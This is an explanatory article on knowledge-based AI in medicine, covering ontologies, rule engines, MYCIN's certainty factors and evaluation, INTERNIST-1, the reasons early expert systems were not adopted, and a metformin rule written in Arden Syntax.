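# Knowledge-based AI in biology and medicine: reasons for its use, evidence and obstacles to adoption

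## What is knowledge-based AI?

Knowledge-based AI, or symbolic AI, is software that reasons over facts, rules and definitions in an explicit form that people can read. For example, such a system may contain a line stating that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a pharmacist who thinks a line is wrong can find it and have it changed. Most of the AI now in the news instead learns from large collections of examples and stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Biology and medicine have used knowledge-based systems since the 1960s, to advise on treatment, check prescriptions, describe the features of rare diseases and search for new uses of existing drugs.

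The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain the scope of the EU's AI Act, count both machine learning and knowledge-based systems as AI. Machine learning gets its knowledge from data, while knowledge-based systems use "rules, facts and relationships encoded by human experts". The guidelines give the example of early programs that used the knowledge of a range of medical experts to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

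### The parts of a system

Much of the vocabulary comes from expert systems, knowledge-based programs that give specialist-level advice in one field. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, written by its builders, divides an expert system into two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds the facts and rules about the subject. The *inference engine* is the program that applies them to a case and derives conclusions. A *rule* is a conditional statement of the form "if A and B are true, then conclude C."

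The engine matches conditions and draws conclusions. It contains no medical knowledge, so it works the same way with rules about asthma or income tax. Because the rules are separate from the engine, an expert can add or correct one without anyone rewriting the program.

Most medical software of this kind now runs inside the *electronic health record*, the hospital or practice system that holds patients' diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and allergies. There it works as *clinical decision support*, which gives clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient. A typical rule, in SNOMED International's *Clinical Decision Support*, alerts the user if the drug is warfarin and the patient is pregnant. SNOMED International maintains SNOMED CT, a very large vocabulary of clinical terms for health records. Besides the knowledge base and the inference engine, such a system needs a way to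 show the clinician its result.

### The amoxicillin example

SNOMED International's *Examples* describes an imaginary patient who develops hives after a course of penicillin V. His physician records a probable penicillin allergy. Several years later, another physician orders amoxicillin to protect him from infection during dental work, and a warning appears.

The allergy entry does not mention amoxicillin, and the order does not mention penicillin. What connects them is an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of thing in a field and how they relate, so that software can infer what follows. Its most common relation is "is a". Stripped down, the system has this to work with:

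```
Health record:  this patient is allergic to penicillins
New order:      amoxicillin, for this patient
Ontology:       amoxicillin is a penicillin
Rule:           IF a patient is allergic to a class of drugs
                AND an order for that patient contains a drug of that class
                THEN warn the prescriber
```

The engine combines the order with the ontology and concludes that the order contains a penicillin. Now both conditions of the rule are true, and the engine issues the warning. Because it got there by separate steps, the system can show them:

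1. The new order contains amoxicillin.
2. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
3. The patient's allergy list contains penicillins.
4. The order therefore contains a drug of a class to which the patient is allergic, and the allergy rule calls for a warning.

A physician who doubts the warning can check each step by looking up the allergy in the record and the classification in the ontology.

The ontology saves whoever writes the rule from having to name every penicillin. Ireland's health service, the HSE, gives flucloxacillin, phenoxymethylpenicillin, benzylpenicillin and co-amoxiclav as further examples in *Penicillin and cephalosporin allergy*, and warns that its list is not exhaustive. Hand-made lists have gaps. In one example from SNOMED International's *Inference Engine*, a rule displays asthma guidelines whenever the diagnosis is on a certain list. Nothing happens when a clinician enters "occasional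 asthma", because nobody put it on the list. A better rule covers asthma and all its subtypes. The engine then follows the "is a" links upwards for as many steps as it takes, such as from severe persistent asthma to severe asthma, and from there to asthma.

"Is a" links do not settle everything. Cephalosporins are a separate class of antibiotic with a structure related to that of penicillins, and some patients react to both. How alike must two drugs be before an order for one triggers a warning about the other? According to SNOMED International's *Enabling Clinical Decision Support*, there is no well-defined threshold, and reliable checking generally needs knowledge from outside the ontology. This is a large part of the work in practice. Han, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems to Detect Antibiotic Allergy*, reviewed 15,535 alerts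 that a rule-based checker produced over four months in 29 Korean hospitals. Only 26.5% were of the amoxicillin kind, where the new drug belongs to the same class as the old one. In 27.9% the ingredient or product was the same, and in 42.2% the new drug merely had a closely similar structure. (The study counted alerts. It did not measure whether patients fared better.)

The facts of the example can also take the form of a *knowledge graph*, a network whose nodes are things and whose labelled links are statements about them. In *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026), each link is a triple $(h, r, t)$: a head, a relation and a tail. The example needs three:

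- (patient, allergic to, penicillins)
- (patient, has an order for, amoxicillin)
- (amoxicillin, is a, penicillins)

Drawn on paper, these links form a triangle, and software could search a whole hospital's data for triangles of the same shape. The warning rule concerns all patients and all classes of drug, so it is not one of the links. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes simple statements such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", which fit in a single link, from general ones such as "all capitals are cities", which need an ontology or a rule. Given both statements, software can deduce that Santiago is a city and add that link to the graph.

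According to *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023), an ontology consists of definitions, while a knowledge graph consists mainly of data, often in huge quantities, and the ontology may be a small part of the graph that gives the data their meaning. The terms differ mostly in emphasis, and people often use them loosely for the same thing. The graphs that biologists search usually link drugs, genes and diseases, not individual patients.

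### Forward and backward chaining

An inference engine can work through its rules in either direction. MYCIN's builders illustrate this with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C."

*Forward chaining* starts from the facts. From A the engine concludes B, and from B it concludes C. In the amoxicillin case, A is the new order, B is the conclusion that the order contains a penicillin, and C, given the allergy on file, is the warning. The engine reaches these conclusions without anyone asking a question. This suits alerts, which are most useful when the prescriber did not think to ask.

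*Backward chaining* starts from a question and works back to the facts needed to answer it. Suppose a physician wants to know whether amoxicillin is unsafe for this patient. The engine searches for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question and finds the allergy rule. That rule requires an allergy to some class that includes amoxicillin, so the engine gets amoxicillin's classes from the ontology and checks the record for an allergy to any of them. If it finds no entry, it can prompt the physician for the information. It will not request the patient's blood pressure, because none of the rules needed to answer the question use it. MYCIN worked mainly like this, and its builders sometimes called it "an evidence-gathering program".

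Forward and backward chaining are equally valid logically, but they behave quite differently in a consultation. Blanks in the record are also awkward for backward chaining, because an empty allergy list may mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. SNOMED CT has a separate entry for "no known allergy", so that a nurse can record that the patient was asked and reported none.

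### How models that learn from data differ

Reviews usually divide clinical decision support systems into knowledge-based systems, which mostly run on IF-THEN rules, and "non-knowledge-based" or data-driven systems, which use machine learning. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption* (Böhm-Hustede, Lubasch and colleagues, 2026) and *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) both make this division. The name "non-knowledge-based" is slightly unfortunate, since a learned model may contain a good deal of medical knowledge, even though that knowledge isn't written down anywhere in it.

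To get the amoxicillin warning from a learned model, a developer would collect the records of many past patients, including their histories, prescriptions and later reactions. A training program would then adjust the model's numbers until its predictions matched what had happened. The developer would not have to specify which drugs are penicillins, and with enough cases the model might pick up risks that no expert had written down. But physicians avoid giving penicillins to patients with a penicillin allergy on file, so the records would contain few reactions among those patients, and a carelessly built model could treat the allergy label as lowering the risk of a reaction. The person who writes the rule avoids this error because she already knows why the label is there.

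Knowledge-based and learned systems also differ in the resources they need. Experts must write and review every rule in a knowledge-based system, and in some areas of medicine they have little evidence to base rules on. According to *Biodiagnostics in an era of global pandemics*, both of these problems limit how large such a system can grow, while learned systems need very large amounts of data and computing power.

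If a knowledge-based system gives a wrong warning, someone can trace the steps that led to it, find the faulty line and edit it. The correction then applies to every later case that depends on that line. Hospitals can maintain the rules themselves or, as SNOMED International's *Knowledge Base* notes, get them from an outside supplier. Either way, the rules need continual updating because medical knowledge keeps changing. A learned model usually has no single line to edit, so its developers change the training data or method, retrain the model, and test whether the fault is gone and whether a new one has appeared elsewhere.

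Rule-based systems apply their rules exactly as written, and this causes many of their errors. Sutton and colleagues describe a system meant to ensure that patients were vaccinated after losing their spleen, which leaves people prone to serious infections. The rule was medically sound, but it triggered an alert only if the loss was recorded on the patient's problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the alert could not trigger for them.

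A system can also apply a rule correctly to a fact that is false. Nearly 20 million adults in the United States report a past reaction to a penicillin, yet serious allergic reactions make up fewer than 1% of cases, according to *Knowledge and Confidence of Physician Assistant Students in Managing Patients*. Real allergies can also fade. The HSE estimates that about 50% of people lose their sensitivity within five years of reacting, and about 80% within ten. The amoxicillin warning may therefore follow correctly from a recorded allergy that the patient no longer has or never had. In SNOMED International's story, the second physician investigated the warning by sending the patient for skin tests, which came back positive.

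Errors in learned models are harder to locate. The output can be plausible but wrong, with no step that a clinician could identify as the mistake. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, call the reasoning of such models opaque. They also worry about hallucination in language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. A model hallucinates when it generates a statement that sounds right but is false, which is a safety problem in medicine.

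### Where the border blurs

Many systems fall somewhere between the two. Rules can allow for uncertainty, for example. MYCIN attached *certainty factors* to its conclusions, numbers that showed how strongly the evidence supported them. IEEE's *Medical expert systems* describes these as an early way to handle uncertainty, before Bayesian networks became the standard one. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how diseases, symptoms and test results depend on one another, with probabilities that the software updates as new evidence arrives. Experts can set those probabilities by judgement, or statisticians can estimate them from patient data.

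The penicillin label lends itself to a small calculation of this sort:

$$P(\text{allergic now}) = P(\text{first reaction was allergic}) \times P(\text{sensitivity has lasted})$$

According to the HSE's figures, the last term is about 0.5 after five years and 0.2 after ten. If a physician judges there was a 50% chance that the first reaction was a true allergy, the chance that a patient with a ten-year-old label is still allergic is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Readers can see and dispute both numbers, as they could a rule, but the first is an expert's guess and the second describes what happens to patients over time. Someone must still decide whether a 10% chance justifies a warning.

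Rules can come from data instead of from an expert. The European Commission counts inductive logic programming, in which software derives human-readable logical rules from examples, among the knowledge-based methods.

Knowledge graphs also blur the distinction between knowledge-based AI and machine learning, because developers often train neural networks on them. A program turns each node into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that nodes with similar connections get similar lists. A model then learns from these lists. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this with the "is a" links of SNOMED CT. They summarised the coded conditions of each hospital admission in 32 numbers and fed these, along with routine measurements such as heart rate, to models that predict which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Nobody could derive these predictions by following the links, even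 though people wrote them.

The same team also gave a language model curated clinical knowledge to use when putting the predictions into words. Researchers call such combinations of learned models and explicit knowledge *neuro-symbolic*, a term that covers very different designs. A language model given the allergy rule can still contradict it. In another design, the language model would only read an old note ("hives after penicillin as a child") and propose an entry for the allergy list, and an ordinary rule would issue the warning. Every step after that entry could then be inspected, and the uncertain part would be whether the model had read the note correctly.

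## Why did biology and medicine turn to symbolic reasoning, and what became of the first systems?

Symbolic methods were medicine's second attempt at computer diagnosis. In the 1960s researchers mostly tried formal techniques such as flow charts, Boolean algebra and decision analysis, which weighs the likelihood of each possible outcome against its value. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that these techniques had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow areas. By the early 1970s several groups had begun to study how experienced clinicians solve problems, hoping to write programs that would do the same.

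### The builders' reasons

MYCIN's builders write in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* that most medical knowledge is not mathematical. Physicians reason with rules of thumb and associations learned from experience, alongside the established facts of physiology. A program that stored such rules more or less as a physician states them therefore seemed a better fit than one that worked only with numbers.

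Jack Myers, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh until 1970, recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that internal medicine had become far too large for any one person to know. Busy practitioners also often failed to think of the right diagnosis even when they had all the relevant facts about a patient, especially if the disease was unusual. A computer's memory could deal with the first problem, and Myers wondered if it might help with the second.

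Statistical programs also needed figures that nobody had. The standard tool was Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a disease in the light of new evidence. Findings in a patient tend to go together (fever and a high white cell count, say), so an exact calculation requires the frequency of each combination of findings in each disease. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in $2^{20}$ ways, more than a million, and MYCIN's cases had roughly 20 to 100 items of data. No hospital sees enough patients with a rare infection to measure all these frequencies. The usual shortcut was to assume that the findings were independent, which Szolovits and Pauker called "clearly wrong" in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*. By contrast, a specialist who had seen only a handful of cases could say that a finding pointed strongly to a disease.

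Researchers also wanted programs that could explain their advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that people are more likely to accept advice from a program that can explain itself, and the MYCIN team believed that purely statistical programs had been rejected largely because they could not. Some support for this hunch came only in 1980, when Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about what an advice program must be able to do. The physicians rated 15 items from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and "Never make an incorrect diagnosis" ranked second to last, at −0.45. The physicians were self-selected, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the 41% who returned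 a postal questionnaire.

Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on MYCIN, had set out his requirements with colleagues in 1974, before the program was finished. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists seven. A consultation program should:

1. meet a documented clinical need, ideally one for which physicians have asked for help
2. be fast, accessible and easy to use
3. teach, where appropriate
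4. explain its advice
5. answer simple questions about its reasoning
6. take in new knowledge
7. let people correct its knowledge easily, ideally without changing the program's code.

The team says this list largely explains why it chose rules. The last four items favour rules quite directly. The first two, which turned out to matter most, are unrelated to how a program stores knowledge.

MYCIN only partly fits another reason that people often give for the turn to symbolic reasoning, which is that medicine had already written down its expertise in classifications and guidelines. Microbiologists had long classified bacteria by stain and shape, but the knowledge of how to choose a treatment was, in the builders' word, "ill-structured". The builders first tried to store it as a network of labelled links, much like a modern knowledge graph, but found it hard to get even a page or two of a medical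 textbook into that form. Asking the specialists to tell them everything they knew was useless too. They succeeded by going through difficult cases one at a time and pressing the specialists to justify each question and decision. This yielded small pieces of knowledge that fitted into single rules, which the specialists could easily read and criticise.

### DENDRAL

Rules of this kind had first proved useful in chemistry. In the mid-1960s the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford to work out the structure of unknown organic compounds. Its data came from a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. The program generated structures that the compound's atoms could form, used rules about how molecules break apart to test each against the recorded fragments, and kept the best matches.

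DENDRAL was the first AI program to rely more on specialised knowledge than on general problem-solving methods, and MYCIN's builders took this idea and the use of rules from it. Either could be called the first expert system, though Newell (1984), in the *Foreword* to the collected MYCIN papers, chooses MYCIN. Chemistry has a clear theory of which atoms can bond to which, so DENDRAL could search systematically through the possible structures. Infectious disease has no comparable theory, so MYCIN had to rely on its rules.

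### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN began as a plan for something closer to today's hospital alerts. The Stanford group had been working on a program that warned of drug interactions, and wanted another that would flag inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. This would have required a specialist's knowledge of antibiotics and a connection between three separate hospital computers, for the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and bacteriology. The group decided to encode the specialist's knowledge first and, as a short-term alternative to connecting the computers, have physicians type in the data.

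The program had about 200 rules in 1975 and between 450 and 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of them in English translation. Here is one, slightly reworded:

```
RULE037
IF    the identity of the organism is not certain
AND   the organism is gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
AND   it is aerobic
THEN  there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs
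      to the Enterobacteriaceae
```

Gram-negative bacteria do not retain the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain, aerobic bacteria grow in the presence of oxygen, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*.

The engine ran each consultation by backward chaining. Its overall goal was to find a treatment if the patient needed one, which depended on which organisms were likely to be present. When it needed an organism's class, it tried RULE037 and so asked the physician for the result of the stain. If an earlier answer had made one of a rule's conditions false, the engine dropped the rule without asking about its other conditions. Because most conclusions were uncertain, it tried every relevant rule, even after one had succeeded, and accumulated the evidence for and against each of the 120 organisms on its list.

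The team's practical motive for working backwards was that the program could lead with questions that physicians could answer in one or two words. If physicians had begun by describing the patient in their own words, the program would have had to understand free English. A physician who wondered why a question was being asked could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer. Typing WHY again showed the rule that would use the first rule's conclusion, and so on towards the original goal.

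MYCIN had no common sense beyond its rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy once maliciously told it that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, and it accepted this.

### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in RULE037 is a certainty factor. These numbers run from −1, for evidence that rules a conclusion out, to +1, for evidence that proves it. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors $x$ and $y$, both positive, the engine combines them like this:

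$$CF = x + y(1 - x)$$

Suppose that one rule supports *Streptococcus* with a factor of 0.6 and another with 0.4:

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.76$$

The first rule moves the total 60% of the way from no support to certainty, and the second moves it 40% of the remaining distance. Applying the rules in the reverse order gives the same total (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76), and partial evidence can never take the total past 1. The engine ignored any conclusion that scored 0.2 or less, because a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease. Two rules at 0.1 each give only 0.19, so they would not make an organism a candidate.

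But what does 0.76 mean? The team had started from Bayes' rule and gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading of the numbers, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. They still offered a definition in terms of probability. For supporting evidence $e$ and a hypothesis $h$, the factor was meant to approximate

$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined the numbers, and a small example makes the trouble visible. Say that 10% of similar patients have the infection. By the definition, a finding with a factor of 0.6 raises the probability to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and a finding with a factor of 0.4 would on its own raise it to 0.46. The combined factor of 0.76 implies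 a probability of about 0.78. If the two findings are independent, both among patients with the infection and among those without it, Bayes' rule gives about 0.93. If the second finding is only an echo of the first and adds nothing, the right answer is still 0.64. MYCIN's formula gives 0.78 either way, because it contains no information about how the findings are related.

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders later conceded that their theoretical justification for certainty factors was flawed. They describe the factors as rules of thumb that combine how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. They had also noticed that many small pieces of evidence could push the certainty factor of every hypothesis towards 0.99.

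This did less damage than one might expect. The team's tests showed that changing a rule's number from 0.7 to 0.8 barely affected the advice. Four or five grades of evidence would have been enough. In severe infections, physicians treat for every organism they seriously suspect, so MYCIN only had to sort organisms roughly into likely and unlikely, and seldom had to rank the likely ones. The same arithmetic would be harder to defend in a field where the physician must settle on one diagnosis.

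### The blinded evaluation

The best evidence on MYCIN's advice comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). An earlier study was hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. This time, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, an infectious disease fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set.

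Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the advice (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
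|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN had the highest score, but it led the best of these specialists by only two ratings out of 80. The ten prescribers differed significantly as a group, but this does not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The results support little more than the claim that MYCIN was as good as the Stanford specialists on ten hard cases.

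The experts agreed surprisingly little. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the judges. The other four would have added a second drug, so they marked MYCIN's advice unacceptable. With no agreed right answer, even an excellent prescriber could not have scored close to 100%.

MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the physicians who had treated the patients covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Nobody used MYCIN's advice to treat a patient, so the study contains no evidence on whether it would have improved care.

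### INTERNIST-1

MYCIN covered infections of the blood and of the membranes around the brain. Myers wanted a program that covered all of internal medicine. He worked with the computer scientist Harry Pople, who knew no medicine, and taught him by going through dozens of published cases and explaining each step of his reasoning. Pople's first program included a good deal of anatomy and disease mechanism. It was very slow and often got caught in loops, so in 1972 they replaced it with a much simpler one.

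INTERNIST-1 stored a profile for each disease, drawn from a list of more than 4,100 possible findings. It scored diseases with three kinds of number:

- *Evoking strength*, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests this disease over all others. A 5 means that the finding practically proves it.
- *Frequency*, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- *Importance*, from 1 to 5, is how badly a finding needs explaining, whatever the diagnosis. A massively enlarged spleen gets 5 and loss of appetite gets 1.

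The program gave a disease points for each of the patient's findings that was in the disease's profile, according to evoking strength. It subtracted points for findings that the disease usually causes but the patient did not have, according to frequency, and for findings that the disease could not explain, according to importance. It added a bonus if the disease was linked to one it had already diagnosed, as a clot in the lung is linked to an inflamed vein in the leg. The points rose more steeply than the grades, so a 5 was worth far more than five 1s.

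The program then compared each disease only with its competitors, meaning diseases that explained the same findings. Two heart diseases could be competitors, but a heart disease and a brain disease were not, because a patient can have both. The program settled on a diagnosis when the leading disease outscored its nearest competitor by a margin based on the value of one practically conclusive finding. It then went on to the findings that were still unexplained. By Myers's recollection, it once made eleven correct diagnoses in a single patient.

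Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 cases that the Massachusetts General Hospital had published as diagnostic exercises. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication 35. This was a respectable result on cases chosen for their difficulty, but they concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other problems, it could not reason about anatomy or the passage of time, sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease, and could not explain its conclusions.

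Some of these faults came from the scoring method. If a disease's profile left out a finding that the disease can cause, that finding counted against the correct diagnosis. Interactions between diseases could also distort the score. Szolovits and Pauker give the example of a patient with two disorders, one that raises the level of an ion in the blood and one that lowers it. The level may then be normal, but a sensible disease profile would not list a normal level as a sign of either disorder. Such cancellation is common because doctors treat nearly every disease they diagnose, and treatment often works by cancelling out an abnormality.

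### Why neither program entered routine care

INTERNIST-1's own evaluation is enough to explain why it was not adopted. MYCIN is more interesting because its advice was good. Its builders meant to test it on the wards but never did, so physicians never had the chance to reject it. The remaining evidence is the builders' account of why they expected to fail, mainly in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. They were well placed to judge, but they were making forecasts without findings from a trial.

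Time was high on their list. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, which the team had never connected to MYCIN. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Telephoning a specialist was easier, and it let the physician begin with the facts that seemed important, whereas MYCIN's users could enter those facts only when the program reached the relevant questions.

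MYCIN's builders had considerable evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed quite satisfied with their own choices. Shortliffe's first requirement was a documented need that physicians had asked for help with, so MYCIN met only half of it. The system did best on the requirements that concern reasoning, such as explaining advice and letting experts correct rules, and fell well short on speed and ease of use. The builders later wrote that they had been naive to expect a demonstrated need and a high-performing tool to be enough for adoption.

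MYCIN's scope was too narrow to justify installing it, since a hospital would have had to acquire an expensive computer for advice on only meningitis and blood infections. The team needed more medical knowledge to broaden the system, but by 1978 the two physicians who had supplied much of what it had were leaving Stanford. Funding was also a problem, because medical funders wanted a finished product, and after the first three years only the computer science side got support. The researchers also admit that they had lost interest in MYCIN and preferred to fix its weaknesses in a new system.

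Of the explanations for why physicians did not use MYCIN, liability has the least evidence. The builders point out that a physician who acts on advice without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, but this is an argument for programs that explain their advice, as MYCIN did. Teach and Shortliffe asked physicians whether consultation programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice claims, and the average answer leaned slightly towards "unlikely". The physicians did expect patients to blame the program for errors, and they expected more government control of medicine and higher costs. No court had considered a case about MYCIN's advice, because nobody was treating patients with it.

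Pople gave a more theoretical explanation in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, arguing that physicians had been slow to adopt diagnostic programs because the programs assume a well-structured problem. Much of a diagnostician's skill goes into working out what the problem is. A program that starts from a prepared list of findings and a fixed list of diseases leaves much of that work to the physician.

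### Were the computers to blame?

The limits of 1970s computers only partly explain why nobody used MYCIN. Its pauses came from an overloaded shared computer. It was written in a version of the programming language LISP that ran on few machines, none of them in hospital wards or doctors' offices. Its builders list the cost of suitable computers among the reasons.

A faster computer would have removed the pauses but not the 50 or 60 questions. The best evidence on this comes from ONCOCIN, which the same group began in 1979 to help manage chemotherapy. It was also written in LISP, yet physicians in Stanford's cancer clinic were using it on a limited scale from May 1981. The team had first studied how information moved through the clinic. Physicians already filled in a paper form at each visit, so ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen and replaced typing with a 21-key pad. Physicians could enter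 items in any order and skip most of them. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced the paperwork, and half an hour of training was enough. A second program worked out the treatment plan while the physician was still entering data, which hid much of the delay.

This case shows that computers from about MYCIN's time could support an expert system that physicians were willing to use. But it involved only one clinic, with oncologists who had helped build the system, so it does not prove that good design would have saved MYCIN.

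Schwartz and colleagues treat speed as one problem among several. The programs that came after MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 reasoned about the causes of a patient's condition, and they were too slow to be practical, even on the fast computers of 1987, if they examined every case in full detail. Schwartz and colleagues describe programs that avoid this by reasoning quickly and shallowly first, then in detail only where that fails. Faster computers would not resolve their main objections to rule-based systems, which were that internal medicine may be too broad to capture in rules and that the rules had no overall diagnostic strategy behind them. They thought programs that could greatly assist physicians were still possible by 2000, but highly unlikely much before then.

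Looking back some years later, Szolovits and Pauker thought the greatest limitation was perhaps the lack of patient data that programs could read, together with the difficulty of fitting advice into a physician's routine. Hospitals lacked electronic records with a shared vocabulary. This was a computing problem only in a loose sense, since faster processors would not have supplied those records.

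### How the reasons held up

The argument against probability has held up worst. Bayesian methods were thought to need impossibly many numbers, but in the 1980s belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, reduced the number by having the author specify only the direct dependencies. If each of 20 yes-or-no findings depends on the disease and on at most one other finding, the network needs no more than four numbers per finding, or 80 in all, compared with over a million for the full table. By the early 1990s researchers had built such systems for muscle diseases, pathology and disorders of blood calcium. Geneticists had published equivalent techniques in 1975 for tracing inheritance in inbred families, but computer scientists did not notice for years. Shortliffe himself changed his mind, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman found that the networks overcome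 many of the limitations of certainty factors.

The promise that experts could change a system's knowledge without touching its program was only partly fulfilled. Adding a rule was easy, but predicting its effect was hard because, according to Schwartz and colleagues, the author must anticipate how each rule will interact with every other. MYCIN's 450 rules form about 101,000 pairs. When several experts contributed, the best solution the MYCIN team found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The knowledge base also needed continual updating. Work on it stopped in 1978, and within five years a new generation of cephalosporins had made much of its advice on antibiotics out of date.

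A computer could hold more of internal medicine than any physician, as Myers hoped, but people had to write, check and revise every disease profile in INTERNIST-1. MYCIN's builders called getting knowledge from experts "the critical bottleneck". INTERNIST-1's profiles became QMR, a reference work that physicians could search for facts or for diagnoses they had overlooked. DXplain, a later program, similarly produces lists of possible diagnoses.

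Judging by the survey, physicians wanted explanations, but providing them was not enough to get a program used. MYCIN's explanations were also less complete than they seemed, because it could show the rule behind a question but not the medical grounds for the rule. This became clear when the team tried to teach students from the same rules. Students found them hard to understand and remember because they left out the causes and the strategy that connected the rules.

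Of the reasons for using symbolic reasoning, the availability of written expertise has perhaps the best record, though it applied least to MYCIN. Cancer treatment protocols were already detailed documents, which ONCOCIN's builders name as an advantage of their field, though specialists still had to add their judgement on unusual situations. By 1987, Schwartz and colleagues could point to only a few small practical uses of rule-based systems in medicine, such as interpreting lung function tests and electrophoresis, a laboratory method that separates proteins. PUFF, a lung function program built with MYCIN's inference engine, took its measurements directly from the instrument, so nobody had to type them in.

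## How do rules work inside a hospital's record system?

MYCIN's users had to type in laboratory results that other computers already held. Electronic health records mostly removed that step. A rule can now use data that laboratories, nurses and pharmacies entered for their own purposes, and can run before anyone asks for advice.

One example is a warning about metformin, a common diabetes drug. In patients with poor kidney function, metformin can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2016), therefore had manufacturers base the kidney-function limits in the drug's labelling on the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories calculate it from a blood test and details such as the patient's age and sex. Patients with an eGFR below 30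 should not take metformin, and the FDA advises against starting it in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45.

### From the guideline to the screen

To turn the first of these recommendations into a warning, a programmer has to specify an event that starts the rule, the data it needs, a condition and an action. Arden Syntax, a language for medical rules, has a separate slot for each. The metformin rule below follows the pattern of the samples in *Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2011) from HL7, an organisation that publishes standards for health data.

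```
data:    metformin_order := event {medication_order
                            where class = metformin};
         egfr := read last ({estimated GFR}
                 where it occurred within the past 3 months);;
evoke:   metformin_order;;
logic:   if egfr is not present then
            no_recent_egfr := true;
            conclude true;
         else
            no_recent_egfr := false;
            if egfr is less than 30 then
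               conclude true;
            endif;
         endif;;
action:  if no_recent_egfr then
            write "No eGFR in the past 3 months. Please order one.";
         else
            write "eGFR is " || egfr || ". Avoid metformin below 30.";
         endif;;
```

An order for metformin starts the rule. The engine then retrieves the patient's latest eGFR, tests it, and displays a message if the logic slot ends in "conclude true".

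The event is hard to define because metformin has many brand names. The FDA lists 21 brands that contain it, and 16 of them combine it with another drug. A rule that searched orders for the word "metformin" could miss an order for Janumet, so this rule needs an ontology, as the penicillin warning did.

The outcome depends on what is in the record:

| Patient's record | Result |
|---|---|
| eGFR of 24, two weeks old | Warning |
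| eGFR of 38, two weeks old | No message, although the FDA advises against starting metformin at this level |
| No eGFR | Request for a test |
| eGFR of 22, five months old | Request for a test, with no mention of the 22 |

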